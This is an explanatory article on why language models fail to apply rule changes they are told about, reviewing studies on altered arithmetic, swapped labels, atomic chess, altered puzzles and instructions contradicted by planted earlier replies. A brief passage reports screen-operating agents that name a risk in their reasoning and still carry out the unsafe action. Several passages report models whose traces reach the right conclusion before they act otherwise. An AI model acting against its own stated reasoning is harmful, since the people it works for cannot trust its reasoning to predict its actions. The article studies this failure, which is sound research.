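# Why language models fail to apply rule changes they are told about, and whether pretending to understand a rule differs from understanding it

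## What it takes to act on a stated rule

A language model is a program that generates text piece by piece, choosing each piece based on the text before it. People direct it mainly by writing to it, and some of what they write concerns rules, such as a shop's refund period or the meaning of a symbol in a table. A model can be told that a rule has changed, repeat the new rule correctly, and still act on the old one.

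Suppose a user tells a model, "From now on, calculate strictly from left to right." By convention, multiplication and division come before addition and subtraction, so 2 + 3 × 4 is 2 + 12, or 14. Under the user's rule, the addition comes first, so the result is 5 × 4, or 20. Simple pocket calculators work this way, carrying out each operation as soon as someone presses the next operator key. The user's instruction is a *stated rule*, meaning that it is written out and the model does not have to infer it from examples.

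If the next question is 2 × 3 + 4, the user can't tell from a reply of 10 whether the model applied the new rule, because both rules give 10. The user can tell only from a *conflict case*, a question on which the old and new rules give different answers.

| Expression | Ordinary convention | Left to right | Conflict case? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 + 3 × 4 | 14 | 20 | yes |
| 10 − 4 ÷ 2 | 8 | 3 | yes |
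| 2 × 3 + 4 | 10 | 10 | no |
| 2 + 3 × 1 | 5 | 5 | no |

The two rules give the same result in the last row, which is easy to overlook because the plus sign comes before the multiplication sign. For any expression of the form a + b × c, the left-to-right result exceeds the ordinary one by a × (c − 1), so the difference is zero when c is 1. A tester who drew half the items from the lower rows would give 50 per cent to a model that had ignored the notice. Conflict cases also help distinguish types of error, since an answer of 14 to the first expression suggests that the model used the old rule, while 19 suggests a miscalculation.

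### Weights and context

A language model passes signals through layers of simple connected units. Each connection has a numerical strength, called a weight. During training, an algorithm adjusts the weights when the model makes mistakes, to improve its performance. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, describes two main stages of training. In pre-training, developers feed the model billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months. In post-training, they refine the model, partly by training it further on selected material and partly by reinforcement learning, which rewards desirable outputs and penalises undesirable ones. Ordinary use of the model after training does not change its weights.

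Sums in textbooks and program code overwhelmingly follow the ordinary order of operations, so training makes 14 a likely continuation of "2 + 3 × 4 =" before any user mentions another rule. This is a *trained pattern*, a way of responding that training has made likely. *Interpreting the Latent Structure of Operator Precedence in Language Models* (Yugeswardeenoo, Nukala and colleagues, 2025) reports signs of this pattern inside one small model, Llama 3.2-3B. In expressions with three numbers and two operators, the same form as 2 + 3 × 4, the model's internal representation of each operator encoded that operator's precedence, and the researchers could change the precedence by swapping parts of those representations between operators.

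A user's message joins the *context*, which is all the text a model has before it when it produces its next word. Anthropic's *context windows*, a guide for developers who use the company's Claude models, likens the context to a "working memory" and distinguishes it from the data used in training. The left-to-right notice is a *change notice*, a message that something has changed, and adding it to the context leaves the model's weights unchanged. To change the weights, someone would have to fine-tune the model, perhaps on thousands of sums worked from left to right. Anthropic describes the effect of fine-tuning as causing a model to represent and mimic the patterns of the new data. A new conversation with the same model starts from the old habit unless the notice is in its context.

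The contrast needs one qualification. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, argue that running a model with a context is mathematically equivalent to running it without that context but with some of its weights slightly altered. Text can therefore temporarily have an effect similar to training. But the alteration is implicit, since the stored weights don't change and the effect depends on the text that produces it.

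*Agent Skill Evolution* (2026) found that dependence in coding agents, which are models that use tools to carry out programming tasks, guided by written instruction files. Deleting a rule from such a file lowered the rate of compliance with it by 0.27 to 0.33 on each of eight models. The drop was only 0.12 when the deleted line duplicated another. That comparison was exploratory and covered 27 cases, but the smaller drop is what one would expect if the models were still following the remaining copy.

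A notice of a rule change also leaves the earlier text in place. *Language Models Keep Abandoned Analyses* (2026) tested nine models on 200 items of the form "The meeting is on Thursday. Correction: The meeting is on Monday." It measured what the models predicted after the words "To confirm, the meeting is on". The control replaced the first sentence with one about a dinner on Thursday, so that the word appeared but had not been withdrawn. In eight of the nine models, the odds of Thursday against Monday were roughly two to ten times higher than in the control (a difference of 0.6 to 2.3 nats). The old statement therefore kept some influence after the correction, though not necessarily enough to produce a wrong answer, since Monday could remain the more likely word.

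### From the notice to the answer

To answer 20, the model has to register the rule, keep it available, recognise that it applies, work out its consequences and act on them. These requirements may not correspond to separate stages inside the model.

Registering the rule means understanding which rule is meant, and the notice in the example is easy to misread. The ordinary convention already includes a left-to-right rule for operators of equal rank, so 10 − 4 + 3 is 9 because the subtraction comes first. A model that takes the notice as a reminder of this rule will still multiply before it adds. It will answer 14, which is consistent with its interpretation of the notice.

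The notice may no longer be in the model's context fifty messages later. Anthropic mentions that chat interfaces can manage context on a "first in, first out" basis, which removes the oldest text. For long conversations, Anthropic recommends compaction, which replaces earlier turns with a summary. If the summary omits the line about calculation, the model answers 14 because nothing in its context suggests otherwise.

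Even when a conversation still fits in the context window, models rely heavily on access to the original wording. *Lost with a Map* (2026), a study of values that change during a dialogue, blocked eight models from using the passage where a relevant value first appeared. Their accuracy on the correct value fell from 47–61 per cent to 20–24 per cent, while blocking other passages of the same length barely changed accuracy. Superseded values also remained accessible where they had first appeared, so a model that looks back through a conversation can find the old value as well as the new one.

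The model must then determine what the rule covers. Suppose the user pastes in a table and asks the model to fill in the last column, and one row reads 2 + 3 × 4. If the model applies the rule only to questions in the chat and not to expressions in a table, it will wrongly write 14. The model can also apply the rule too broadly, for example by charging £20 for three items at £4 each plus a £2 delivery fee. The order costs £14 under any convention for reading written expressions.

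Working out the consequences of a rule gets harder as expressions grow. Evaluating 2 + 3 × 4 − 6 ÷ 2 from left to right gives 5, 20, 14 and finally 7, while the ordinary convention gives 11. A model that starts correctly and reaches 20, but then goes back to dividing first, will subtract 3 and answer 17, which is wrong under both rules. A tester who counted only old-rule answers would miss this failure, even though the model made it by applying the old rule partway through.

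Finally, the result has to reach the output. Many current models write a *reasoning trace*, intermediate text that comes before the final answer or action. The trace may contain "5 × 4 = 20" while the final answer is still 14. An agent might also explain the rule correctly but then pass the expression to a programming tool that multiplies first.

Most of these failures produce the same answer, 14. Testers can therefore use a conflict case to tell which rule the model followed, but not at which step it went wrong. To narrow that down, they can separately ask the model to state the rule and compare the two results. The *stating-applying gap* is the difference between how often a model states a rule correctly and how often it acts on it.

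Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics*, gave eleven models short programs along with formal rules that swapped the meanings of familiar operators, so that "+" stood for subtraction. Before asking for the programs' results, they tested whether the models could match each formal rule to its description in plain English, and the reverse, from five options. Most models scored close to full marks, so an inability to read individual rules is unlikely to explain why those models later ran the programs wrongly.

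### What the new rule competes with

In the left-to-right example, the pattern that conflicts with the new rule comes from training. Even if the notice is the first message in the conversation, and the model has no earlier sums to copy, its habitual answer is still 14. A stated rule *overrides* a pattern when the two give different answers and the model follows the rule.

The rival can also come from the conversation itself. Suppose the user and the model have worked through twenty sums from left to right, and the user then writes, "Go back to the ordinary order of operations." Training now favours the new instruction, but the earlier sums favour the left-to-right answer, 20. They have created a *conversation pattern*, a way of responding set by earlier turns or examples in the same context. In either case, the model has two possible continuations, each with some probability, and the notice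 has to make the right one more likely.

Some new rules don't conflict with any rule the model already knows. For example, a user may define a ◊ b as "double a, then add b", so that 2 ◊ 3 is 7. If the model gets this wrong, it has misread the definition or miscalculated, because it had no competing rule for the symbol to fall back on. Such a failure is therefore little evidence of whether the model can override a habit.

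The programming experiment shows how much the distinction matters. Besides the version with exchanged meanings, Thimmaiah and colleagues wrote the same programs with characters from the rarely used Caucasian Albanian script and defined those characters in the rules. The unfamiliar symbols brought no trained meaning with them. On the programs written by people, and in one of the two rule notations, the models predicted the correct final values at these rates:

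| Model | Unfamiliar symbols | Familiar symbols, exchanged meanings |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 98% |
| GPT-5-mini | 99% | 79% |
| o3-mini | 95% | 63% |
| QwQ 32B | 86% | 7% |

Three of these four models applied a new rule far better than a rule that contradicted a familiar one. The unfamiliar script cannot have made the programs easier to read, so the natural explanation is that the trained meanings of the familiar symbols interfered. Gemini 2.5 Pro did not have this difficulty, at least on short programs, so it was not universal even among 2025 models.

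An instruction can override a word's trained meaning and still be overridden by a later sentence that uses the word normally. In *Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following*, Goworek and Dubossarsky (2026) instructed Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct to interpret one word as another, for example "letter" as "mouse", and then had it complete sentences such as "The cat chased the tiny gray". Averaged over 870 word pairs, the probability of the instructed word (here "letter") rose from 0 to 59 per cent, and that of the ordinary word ("mouse") fell from 18 to 2 per cent. But when the researchers inserted a single ordinary sentence such as "The mouse eats crumbs" after the instruction, the model's preference flipped back to "mouse". Without the instruction, intervening sentences had almost no effect.

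Some notices of a rule change, such as "calculate strictly from left to right", include the new rule, while others, such as "the way we calculate has changed", do not. A model given the second kind has reason to doubt that 2 + 3 × 4 is 14, but it must still work out the new rule, and one example may not be enough. If the model is told that the answer is now 20, the new rule could be to calculate from left to right or to add before multiplying. The expression 2 × 3 + 4 would distinguish the two, since it gives 10 under the first rule and 14 under the second. A model that guesses the wrong rule here has made a poor inference, which is a different fault from disregarding a rule it has in writing.

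Other tests give agents no notice that a rule has changed. In *Continual Enterprise World Model Discovery in Dynamic Systems* (2026), agents explore a simulated business system with 25 hidden rules, and the researchers then modify one rule, add another and switch off a third. The third had recomputed a line item's total from its quantity and unit cost. "Nothing announces the change", and the only sign of it is that the total stops updating. An agent that misses this has failed to detect a change, so its failure is not evidence about models that are told the new rule in plain words.

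### After "Understood"

Suppose a user states the left-to-right rule plainly, the model replies "Understood", and it then answers 14 instead of 20 when asked for 2 + 3 × 4. One might call this a slip, like that of a person who knows a friend has moved house but drives to the old address anyway. In that case the model understood the rule but failed to carry it out. One might instead say that it never understood, because "Understood" is simply a likely thing to write after an instruction, and being able to use a rule is part of understanding it. Or one might call the reply a pretence, although that seems to require more than a false "Understood", since people who wrongly think they have followed an explanation are not pretending. The exchange alone is compatible with all three descriptions, but the first two lead to different expectations. If the error was a slip, such errors should be occasional,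 and the model should get most other conflict cases right. If the model didn't understand the rule, it should fail in many of those cases, and perhaps also when the user asks what the rule implies. It is harder to say whether anything in a model's behaviour could mark out a pretence.

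## Experiments in which a stated rule contradicts training

To test whether a model can apply a rule that contradicts its training, researchers give it many questions under that rule and compare its score with its score under the familiar one. They also check separately whether the model understands the new rule. They need more than one question because a model that says "Understood" and then answers wrongly may have made a mistake or may never have grasped the rule. *Reasoning or Reciting?* (Wu, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) used this method on eleven tasks, including adding numbers in bases other than 10, running programs in an invented version of Python that counts list positions from 1 instead of 0, and judging whether chess openings were legal when the knights and bishops had swapped starting squares.

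Addition in base 9 shows how an altered task differs from the original, because a column carries when it reaches nine instead of ten. The right-hand column of 27 + 35 adds up to twelve, which is one nine and three, so the answer is 63 instead of the usual 62. But 21 + 34 is 55 in both base 9 and base 10 because neither column carries, so it isn't a conflict case.

For each task, the researchers also wrote a comprehension check, a much easier question whose answer still depends on the altered condition. In base 9 the number after 28 is 30, and a model that answers 29 has missed the change. For chess, the check asked where the knights and bishops start.

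The four models (GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 1.3 and the second-largest version of PaLM 2) did consistently worse on the altered tasks, though mostly better than chance. In arithmetic, accuracy sometimes fell from near-perfect to near-zero. GPT-4 usually passed the comprehension checks, so misreading the condition explains little of its drop in accuracy. In one task, the models had to write code to draw an object flipped or rotated, along with a line at the top of the canvas that should move in the same way. GPT-4 moved the line correctly but did not turn the house or penguin in the same picture.

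Wu and colleagues concede that some altered tasks may be inherently harder. Base 11 needs an extra digit, and sums in base 9 are longer on average. But familiarity with the altered condition evidently mattered. All the models did better in bases 8 and 16, which programmers use, than in the rarely used bases 9 and 11. Base 16 needs six extra digits, so if only difficulty mattered, the models should have done worse in it. GPT-4 also handled a common alternative guitar tuning better than rare ones.

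The models did more than recite stored answers, however. GPT-4's accuracy fell in every base as the sums lengthened from two digits to three and four, although much more slowly in base 10. Models that were stronger on the ordinary version of a task were usually stronger on the altered version too, which suggests that both versions use some of the same skill and that memorised results give extra help in the familiar one. Providing up to sixteen worked examples narrowed the gap in arithmetic, but the benefit levelled off while the gap in bases 9, 11 and 16 was still substantial.

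### The reply about counting

A model can also fail an altered task because of a weakness unrelated to the old rule. Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024) argued this about letter puzzles in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*. Hodel and West, and separately Lewis and Mitchell, had found that GPT models did worse at completing letter patterns when the alphabet was shuffled. One shuffled alphabet began x y l k w b f z t n. If "x y l k" becomes "x y l w", then "b f z t" should become "b f z n", because n now follows t instead of u. Some puzzles used steps of two places instead of one.

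Webb and colleagues suspected that GPT-4 could identify the pattern but could not reliably count positions in an unfamiliar list. They let it write and run code, which it used only to look up the positions of letters. With code, GPT-4 performed about as well as the 196 people who attempted the same kinds of puzzle, and without code it did significantly worse than they did.

The two versions differed in more than their ability to count, though. The version without code was told to give only the answer, while the version with code typically wrote out its reasoning at length, which could have helped by itself. Webb and colleagues also tested only letter puzzles, and their objection about counting applies less well to some of Wu and colleagues' tasks. Finding the seventh note of a melody requires counting in its usual key as well as in a new one, so poor counting should lower both scores. Even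 so, a low score on an altered task does not by itself show that a model is still applying the old rule.

### Labels with swapped meanings

In another early version of the design, models had to work out the contradictory rule from examples. In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, Wei and colleagues (2023) showed models texts with labels, such as film reviews marked "positive" or "negative", and then asked for the label of a new text. In the critical condition, every example had the wrong label. The researchers still scored the answers against the true labels, so a model that followed the swapped labels would score well below 50 per cent.

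The accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3 per cent with correctly labelled examples to 22.5 per cent when the labels were swapped. Reversing every original answer would have given 9.7 per cent, so the model followed the swap on most items but not all. Small models hardly changed their answers, and the GPT-3 models dropped only to guessing level. Larger models presumably have stronger learned associations with the word "positive", yet they followed the swapped labels more often.

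Training models to follow instructions made them less likely to follow swapped labels. With all labels swapped, Google's PaLM models scored as low as 31 per cent against the original labels, but versions further trained on tasks phrased as instructions never scored below guessing level. Those versions did better than the originals when the labels were arbitrary words such as "foo" and "bar". Wei and colleagues conclude that the extra training improved the models' ability to learn new labels but strengthened their reliance on ordinary meanings more. *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* (2023) reports that training on arbitrary labels restored some of the lost flexibility, even though that training included no swapped labels.

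A failure on swapped labels is harder to interpret than a failure on a written rule, because the model may not have detected the swap. *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025) found that small models' answers matched the swapped labels on 51.6 and 52.6 per cent of items in two sets of film reviews, which is about chance. The paper also reports a "semantic override rate" of exactly zero, but this is an artefact of the definition. An answer counted as an override only if it matched both the true label and the swapped one, which is impossible when the two are opposites.

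### Atomic chess

Experiments from 2023 provide little evidence about current systems. A more recent experiment tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 on atomic chess, a variant with the same board, pieces and notation as ordinary chess but a different capture rule. According to the Internet Chess Club's rules page, *ATOMIC*, a capture causes an explosion that removes the captured piece, the capturing piece and any pieces other than pawns on the surrounding squares. A player wins by capturing or blowing up the opponent's king, and may not make a move that destroys their own king.

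Atomic chess makes some normally good captures bad and some normally bad ones good. Taking an undefended rook with a queen is usually an excellent move, but in atomic chess the queen disappears too, along with any friendly piece beside the rook. Conversely, suppose White has a knight on g5 and the black king is still on its starting square, e8. If the knight takes the pawn on f7, the king can ordinarily capture it, but in atomic chess the move wins at once because it also removes the king, which is next to f7.

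*Unpropagated Refutation in Atomic Chess* (Co and Konuganti, workshop paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning) tested models on 200 positions in which the best move in ordinary chess is a severe blunder under atomic rules. Half the positions came from ordinary games and half from atomic games on the chess site Lichess. The models chose moves for the same positions under each set of rules, and the instructions stated the atomic rule word for word.

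The researchers measured how much each move lowered the player's chance of winning compared with the best available move. If the best move leaves a player with a 70 per cent chance and the chosen move leaves 40 per cent, the loss is 30 percentage points. The average loss was 2.1 to 4.6 times as large under atomic rules as under ordinary ones. These ratios don't show how badly the models played, since an increase from 5 points to 20 and one from 15 to 60 both give a ratio of 4.

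Atomic chess might simply be harder than ordinary chess, or mistakes in it might do more damage, since one capture can end the game. The selection of positions adds to this problem, because every chosen position has at least one disastrous move under atomic rules but may not have an equally disastrous one under ordinary rules. A player choosing moves at random could therefore do worse under atomic rules, even with no habits from ordinary chess.

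The difficulty of atomic chess is unlikely to explain the whole gap. Co and Konuganti report in *Probing Policy-Level Memorization in Reasoning LLMs via Atomic Chess* that a comparison on unselected positions hid the effect. If atomic chess were uniformly harder for the models, they should have done worse on those positions too. A sharper test would use positions with an equally serious atomic blunder that is *not* the best ordinary move. If the models played those blunders less often, their tendency to choose the best ordinary move would be the likely cause.

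The models did take the rule into account, since their performance collapsed when the researchers removed it from the instructions. More reasoning narrowed the gap but did not close it, and weak chess may explain some of what remains. *Game Arena* (2026), a tournament between language models, rated the tested models' predecessors, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, at 933 and 236 in ordinary chess, while the leader, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, reached 1325. Using the same positions under both rules controls for general weakness only if that weakness lowers performance about equally in both games.

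### Rejecting a move and then playing it

The reasoning traces also show models considering a move, correctly working out that it was bad under atomic rules, and then choosing it anyway. When the models acted as agents, they submitted the rejected move through a tool. Co and Konuganti call this error *unpropagated refutation*. *Atomic Chess as a Counterfactual Benchmark for Quantifying Rule-Conditioned Generalization* identifies it as the main failure in applying the rule to the choice of a move.

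A move counts as a severe blunder only if a much better move was available, so a lack of better options can't explain why a model made one by playing a move it had already rejected. The model can't have been entirely ignorant of the rule, because it had just used the rule to evaluate that move. But this evidence comes from selected traces, and it doesn't establish how much of the total loss the error caused.

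The same mismatch between reasoning and action appears when no rule has changed. *Just Do It!?* (2025) examined agents that operate computer programs through the screen, and found cases where an agent named a risk or a safer alternative in its reasoning and then carried out the unsafe action. When asked to reflect, the agents sometimes described the harm more explicitly and still proceeded. In those cases, the user's request competed with the agent's reasoning, rather than a rule from training. Agents may therefore have a general weakness in acting on their reasoning, which rule changes expose.

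One possible remedy is to make the refutation a separate step before the action. *Action Verification through Conjecture and Refutation for Language Model Agents* (2026) describes a procedure in which an agent proposes an action, writes down specific suspicions about it, and then gathers evidence to test them. On the harder part of AppWorld, a test of tasks across simulated apps, agents using the procedure achieved 84.7 per cent of task goals, 14.9 percentage points above the best alternative. Writing down suspicions helped substantially only if the agent settled on them before looking for evidence. The tasks did not involve rules that contradict training, so the method is still untested on atomic chess.

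### Familiar problems with a changed condition

Chess requires a long calculation after the model has read the rule. Altered puzzles can require almost none, so difficulty is a less likely explanation for failure. Jang, Kim and colleagues (2025) assembled 84 altered mathematics problems and 80 altered puzzles in *Reasoning Model is Stubborn*. One puzzle was based on the Fibonacci rabbits, which breed every month and multiply in a well-known sequence. In the altered version, the pair was "permanently infertile", so there would never be more than two rabbits. A reasoning model interpreted this as temporarily infertile and gave the usual sequence.

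Another problem included a statement that it was not the Tower of Hanoi, the classic puzzle of moving discs between pegs. The model took the statement for a typing error and used the Tower of Hanoi solution. Jang and colleagues call the general tendency *reasoning rigidity*. Besides distrusting the input, as in this example, models reinterpreted a plain condition until it fitted the familiar problem, or attended to only part of the instructions.

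Most comparisons paired a model that answers more directly with a version trained or set to write a long reasoning trace first. The researchers used another language model to judge whether each response recognised the altered condition, then calculated accuracy among the responses that did. The table gives some of these results. Its mathematics column covers problems adapted from AIME, an American school competition.

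| Model | Altered mathematics, without → with long reasoning | Altered puzzles, without → with long reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 46% → 24% | 74% → 38% |
| Qwen3-32B | 45% → 33% | 74% → 38% |
| DeepSeek V3 → R1 | 55% → 49% | 66% → 52% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 58% → 57% | 80% → 66% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 59% → 50% | 70% → 69% |

On the puzzles, long reasoning raised the share of Qwen3-235B's responses that recognised the condition from 86 to 97 per cent, while its overall accuracy fell from 65 to 38 per cent. The fall in accuracy matters because it doesn't depend on the judge, which assessed similarity to the correct solution and might have excluded wrong short answers too readily. Long reasoning made almost no difference to Gemini 2.5 Flash's results on the puzzles.

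To find where the reasoning went wrong, Jang and colleagues compared each paragraph of a trace with the solutions to the original and altered problems. Accuracy held up until about 40 per cent of the paragraphs were closer to the original solution than to the altered one, then fell sharply. When reasoning models answered wrongly, their traces grew more similar to the original solution as they went on, so a model could start correctly and still stop following the altered condition.

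The mathematics scores need more caution than the puzzle scores, because some of the answer keys are wrong. One sample problem asks for the real solutions of (x² + 2x + 1)/(x² − 1) = 2, and the key lists 3 and −1. But −1 makes the denominator zero, so only 3 is correct. Another asks for the smallest positive value of (abc − def)/(ghi), using the digits 1 to 9 once each, with a to f drawn from six consecutive numbers. The key gives 1/36, but (1 × 5 × 6 − 2 × 3 × 4)/(7 × 8 × 9) is 1/84, which is smaller. A model that checks its work would lose marks on such problems, which could make long reasoning look more harmful than it is.

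The attempted remedies had mixed results. Forcing Qwen3-32B to answer after about 2,000 tokens raised its accuracy on the altered AIME problems from 33 to 54 per cent, but cut its accuracy on the originals from 75 to 31 per cent. The researchers also tried three hints telling the model that the problem contained no typing errors and that it should follow the instructions as written. The best hint brought accuracy on the altered problems to 45 per cent without lowering it on the originals, although the margins of error overlapped. The hints should have helped more if the model had disregarded conditions only because it suspected typing errors. More reasoning isn't always harmful, since OpenAI's o4-mini did better on the altered problems at medium effort than at low effort.

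### Recalling the wrong solution

*PHANTOM RECALL* (Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues, 2025) tested eleven models on 25 well-known puzzles and 149 altered versions. The models were close to perfect on the originals. On the altered versions, human evaluators marked 60 per cent of answers correct for o3, 58 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 54 for Claude Sonnet 4, 48 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 46 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 30 for GPT-4o. Five smaller open models scored between 22 and 50 per cent.

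A model can respond to an altered puzzle with the solution to the original. In a familiar riddle, a condemned man must choose between a room of fire, a room of gunmen and a room of lions that have not eaten for three years. He should choose the lions, because they have starved to death. In an altered version, the lions had not eaten for three days. One model still chose the lions and explained that after three days they would probably be dead. Lions can go without food for much longer than that, so the explanation makes sense only as a carryover from the original riddle.

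Other failures are less clear. In one puzzle, three ants on the corners of a triangle "randomly pick the clockwise direction", and the model must give the probability that two collide. The intended answer is zero, since all three walk the same way. Three models answered 3/4, which is correct for the original puzzle, where each ant picks a direction at random. One of them explained that it was reading the sentence that way. The wording is so odd that a person might do the same. The wording "all three ants walk clockwise" would have tested whether the models follow the condition without including what looks like a mistake.

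The five open models did better when given a longer prompt with instructions to read the problem twice, avoid memorised solutions and unstated assumptions, and check their answer against the question. Accuracy rose by 4.7 to 10.1 percentage points, but most of the errors remained despite the explicit warning against memorised solutions. The best model, Qwen, went from 49.7 to 56.4 per cent.

In *PHANTOM RECALL*, the "thinking" models did better. Of the 149 altered puzzles, o3 alone solved 48 and GPT-4o alone solved 3. This seems to conflict with Jang and colleagues' results on the value of reasoning, but o3 and GPT-4o differ in more than whether they reason at length, as do Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash and the two versions of Claude. Jang and colleagues switched reasoning on and off in the same model for Qwen3, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, so their comparison is better evidence about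 the effect of reasoning itself. The scores in *PHANTOM RECALL* suggest that more capable models can do better overall despite any such effect.

### What a lower score can mean

To tell whether a model fails out of habit or because a new rule is hard to apply, testers can include an equally new rule that doesn't conflict with a familiar one, as Thimmaiah and colleagues did with their unfamiliar symbols. For chess, testers could invent a game of similar complexity with its own pieces and notation. If models played it as badly as they play atomic chess, the rules of standard chess would no longer be a good explanation for their mistakes.

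Models can sometimes apply a stated rule that contradicts their training, as the results for Gemini 2.5 Pro on exchanged operators and for Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on redefined words show. A failure in one of these tests therefore shows only that a particular model failed at a particular task. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, the most recent models tested on atomic chess, date from early 2026, so their scores don't establish how later models would perform.

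The scores also do not measure how often a rule change would go wrong in ordinary use, because researchers choose items that maximise the conflict. If a shop extends its refund period from 14 days to 30, an assistant that still uses the old limit will give the wrong answer only to customers who ask between day 15 and day 30. It could handle most requests correctly without applying the new rule. In a real conversation, the assistant may also have answered several customers' questions under the old limit before being told of the change, whereas the experiments with altered sums, chess positions and puzzles included no such earlier answers.

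## Experiments in which a stated rule contradicts earlier turns of the conversation

If an assistant's context contains ten replies telling customers about a 14-day refund limit, the assistant is more likely to give that limit again, even after the shop announces a 30-day limit. Researchers can measure how strong such patterns are by writing the assistant's earlier replies themselves, since a model receives both its own replies and the user's messages as text.

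*Do as I Say, Not as I Do* (Camassa and Shiller, 2026) tested 13 models this way. In one version, the user's first message asked the model to answer every question with "USA". The researchers then inserted 1 to 50 prewritten exchanges in which the user asked a factual question, such as the capital of Ireland, and the assistant answered "EU". The model then wrote its own answer to one more question. A reply of "USA" followed the instruction, and "EU" followed the pattern. The researchers ran 420 such conversations per model for each instruction, 35 at each of twelve lengths.

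Writing "USA" takes no skill, so the difficulty of the new rule can't explain a failure here, although it might explain one in atomic chess. But the instruction comes before the replies that contradict it, whereas in an ordinary rule change, such as a shop announcing a new limit, the new rule comes after the replies that followed the old one.

### When the models switched

Five of the instructions asked for a fixed reply. Besides "USA", these were "I love being helpful", "I hate being helpful", "The earth is round" and "The earth is flat". For each of these four, the planted replies stated the opposite. Eight others asked for a kind of reply, so the wording varied from turn to turn. For example, the user asked for each question to be translated into Russian while the planted replies were in French, or for code in JavaScript while they used Python. The rest contrasted a casual persona with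 a formal one, or claiming to like being helpful with claiming to dislike it.

On average, the models followed the instruction in 27 per cent of conversations with fixed replies and 43 per cent of those with varied replies. The table gives each model's average over all lengths and the number of planted replies at which its rate first fell to 50 per cent or below.

| Model | Fixed replies: followed instruction | Half or below at | Varied replies: followed instruction | Half or below at |
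|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 99% | never | 70% | 22 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 89% | 50 | 57% | 16 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49% | 16 | 67% | 22 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 41% | 8 | 62% | 16 |
| Gemma-3 12B | 26% | 3 | 32% | 4 |
| Kimi K2 | 13% | 2 | 54% | 11 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 11% | 2 | 22% | 3 |
| GPT-5.2, no reasoning | 10% | 1 | 57% | 43 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 8% | 2 | 38% | 6 |
| Qwen3 30B | 4% | 2 | 42% | 6 |
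| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2% | 1 | 19% | 2 |
| Hermes-4 70B | 2% | 1 | 4% | 1 |
| Qwen3 235B | 1% | 1 | 32% | 6 |

With fixed replies, nine of the 13 models were following the instruction half the time or less by the third planted reply. Llama 3.3 still followed it 95 per cent of the time after 50 planted replies, and Camassa and Shiller call the reason an open question. Neither a model's score on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, nor its score on IFBench, a test of instruction-following, significantly predicted how well it resisted the planted replies, although 13 models are too few to rule out a moderate relationship.

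Training OLMo 3.1 32B on pairs of better and worse replies made some difference. After a single planted fixed reply, the version from before this training followed the instruction 43 per cent of the time, and the version from after it did so 85 per cent of the time. By 16 planted replies, both had fallen to zero.

### Instructions that agree with training

Claude Opus 4.6 followed instructions to always give a fixed reply 87 per cent of the time when they agreed with its trained values or with fact, and 6 per cent of the time when they didn't. It kept writing that the earth is round after many replies that called it flat, but it rarely kept writing that the earth is flat after many replies that called it round. Its overall average implies a rate of about 60 per cent for the neutral "USA" instruction.

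When the instruction agrees with the model's training, only the earlier conversation works against it. In the other cases, training and the conversation both work against the instruction, and this model hardly ever followed it. The planted replies may not fully explain the 6 per cent figure, however. Opus 4.6 might decline to write "I hate being helpful" even in a fresh conversation, and the experiment didn't test this, since its shortest conversation already contained one contrary reply.

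Most models showed a much smaller difference. Averaged over all 13, the rate was 32 per cent for "I love being helpful" and 18 per cent for "I hate being helpful". For the true and false statements about the earth, the rates were 33 and 23 per cent. When the models had to express a liking or dislike for being helpful in varied replies, Opus 4.6's gap shrank to one percentage point. GPT-5.2's gap was 48 points, while Kimi K2 followed the instruction to express dislike more often, by 51 points. Trained values evidently matter, but their effect varies between models.

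### Why variety might help

The models may have kept following the rule longer when the planted replies varied because they had to read the question in order to translate or answer it. Or a run of identical words may be easier to copy than a run of different sentences. To tell these explanations apart, Camassa and Shiller ran two more tasks on three models. In one, the model had to read each question and classify it with a single word, "science" or "humanities", while the planted replies all said "economics". In the other, it had to ignore the question and write a few sentences about a random animal, while the planted replies were about geography, or the reverse.

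GPT-5.2 followed the instruction in 17 per cent of the classification conversations, but in 79 and 94 per cent of the conversations in the two versions with random facts. Gemma-3 27B followed it in 20 per cent of the classification conversations and about 40 per cent of those with random facts. Camassa and Shiller conclude that models follow an instruction more often when the replies vary, and that engaging with the question does not have this effect. Llama 3.3 is a counterexample, with 93 per cent on classification and only 51 and 73 per cent with random facts. Both Llama models also did better with fixed replies in the main experiment, so the explanation fits only some models.

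### Correct reasoning, wrong reply

Both models scored much higher when they could reason before replying. Hermes-4 rose from 2 to 68 per cent with fixed replies and from 4 to 60 per cent with varied ones. GPT-5.2, at a medium reasoning setting, reached 64 and 92 per cent. For GPT-5.2 without reasoning, the paper gives two fixed-reply averages, 17 per cent in this comparison and 10 per cent in its main results. The table above uses the 10 per cent figure, which also appears in the paper's appendix on self-prediction. The improvement is large on either figure, but both models still got about a third of the fixed replies wrong with reasoning.

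In one reasoning trace, after eight exchanges under the "USA" instruction, Hermes-4 identified the earlier "EU" replies as a mistake, repeated the user's instruction, and concluded that the response should be "USA", but its final reply was "EU". The atomic chess models made the same kind of error when they rejected a move in their reasoning and then played it.

In two other traces, the reasoning itself went wrong. After 43 French translations, Hermes-4 went back and forth over the conflict and decided that the user had probably meant French all along. In a conversation where the user had asked for "I hate being helpful", the model concluded that the assistant's programming made it avoid negative statements and replied "I love being helpful". Camassa and Shiller chose these three traces as illustrations and don't report how common each error was.

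### Models predicting their own replies

In a separate run with the fixed-reply instructions, the researchers asked each model before the last question whether it would follow the instruction or the pattern. The predictions were right 83.5 per cent of the time. This is a modest improvement over always predicting "pattern", which would have been right 73 per cent of the time because the models mostly followed the pattern.

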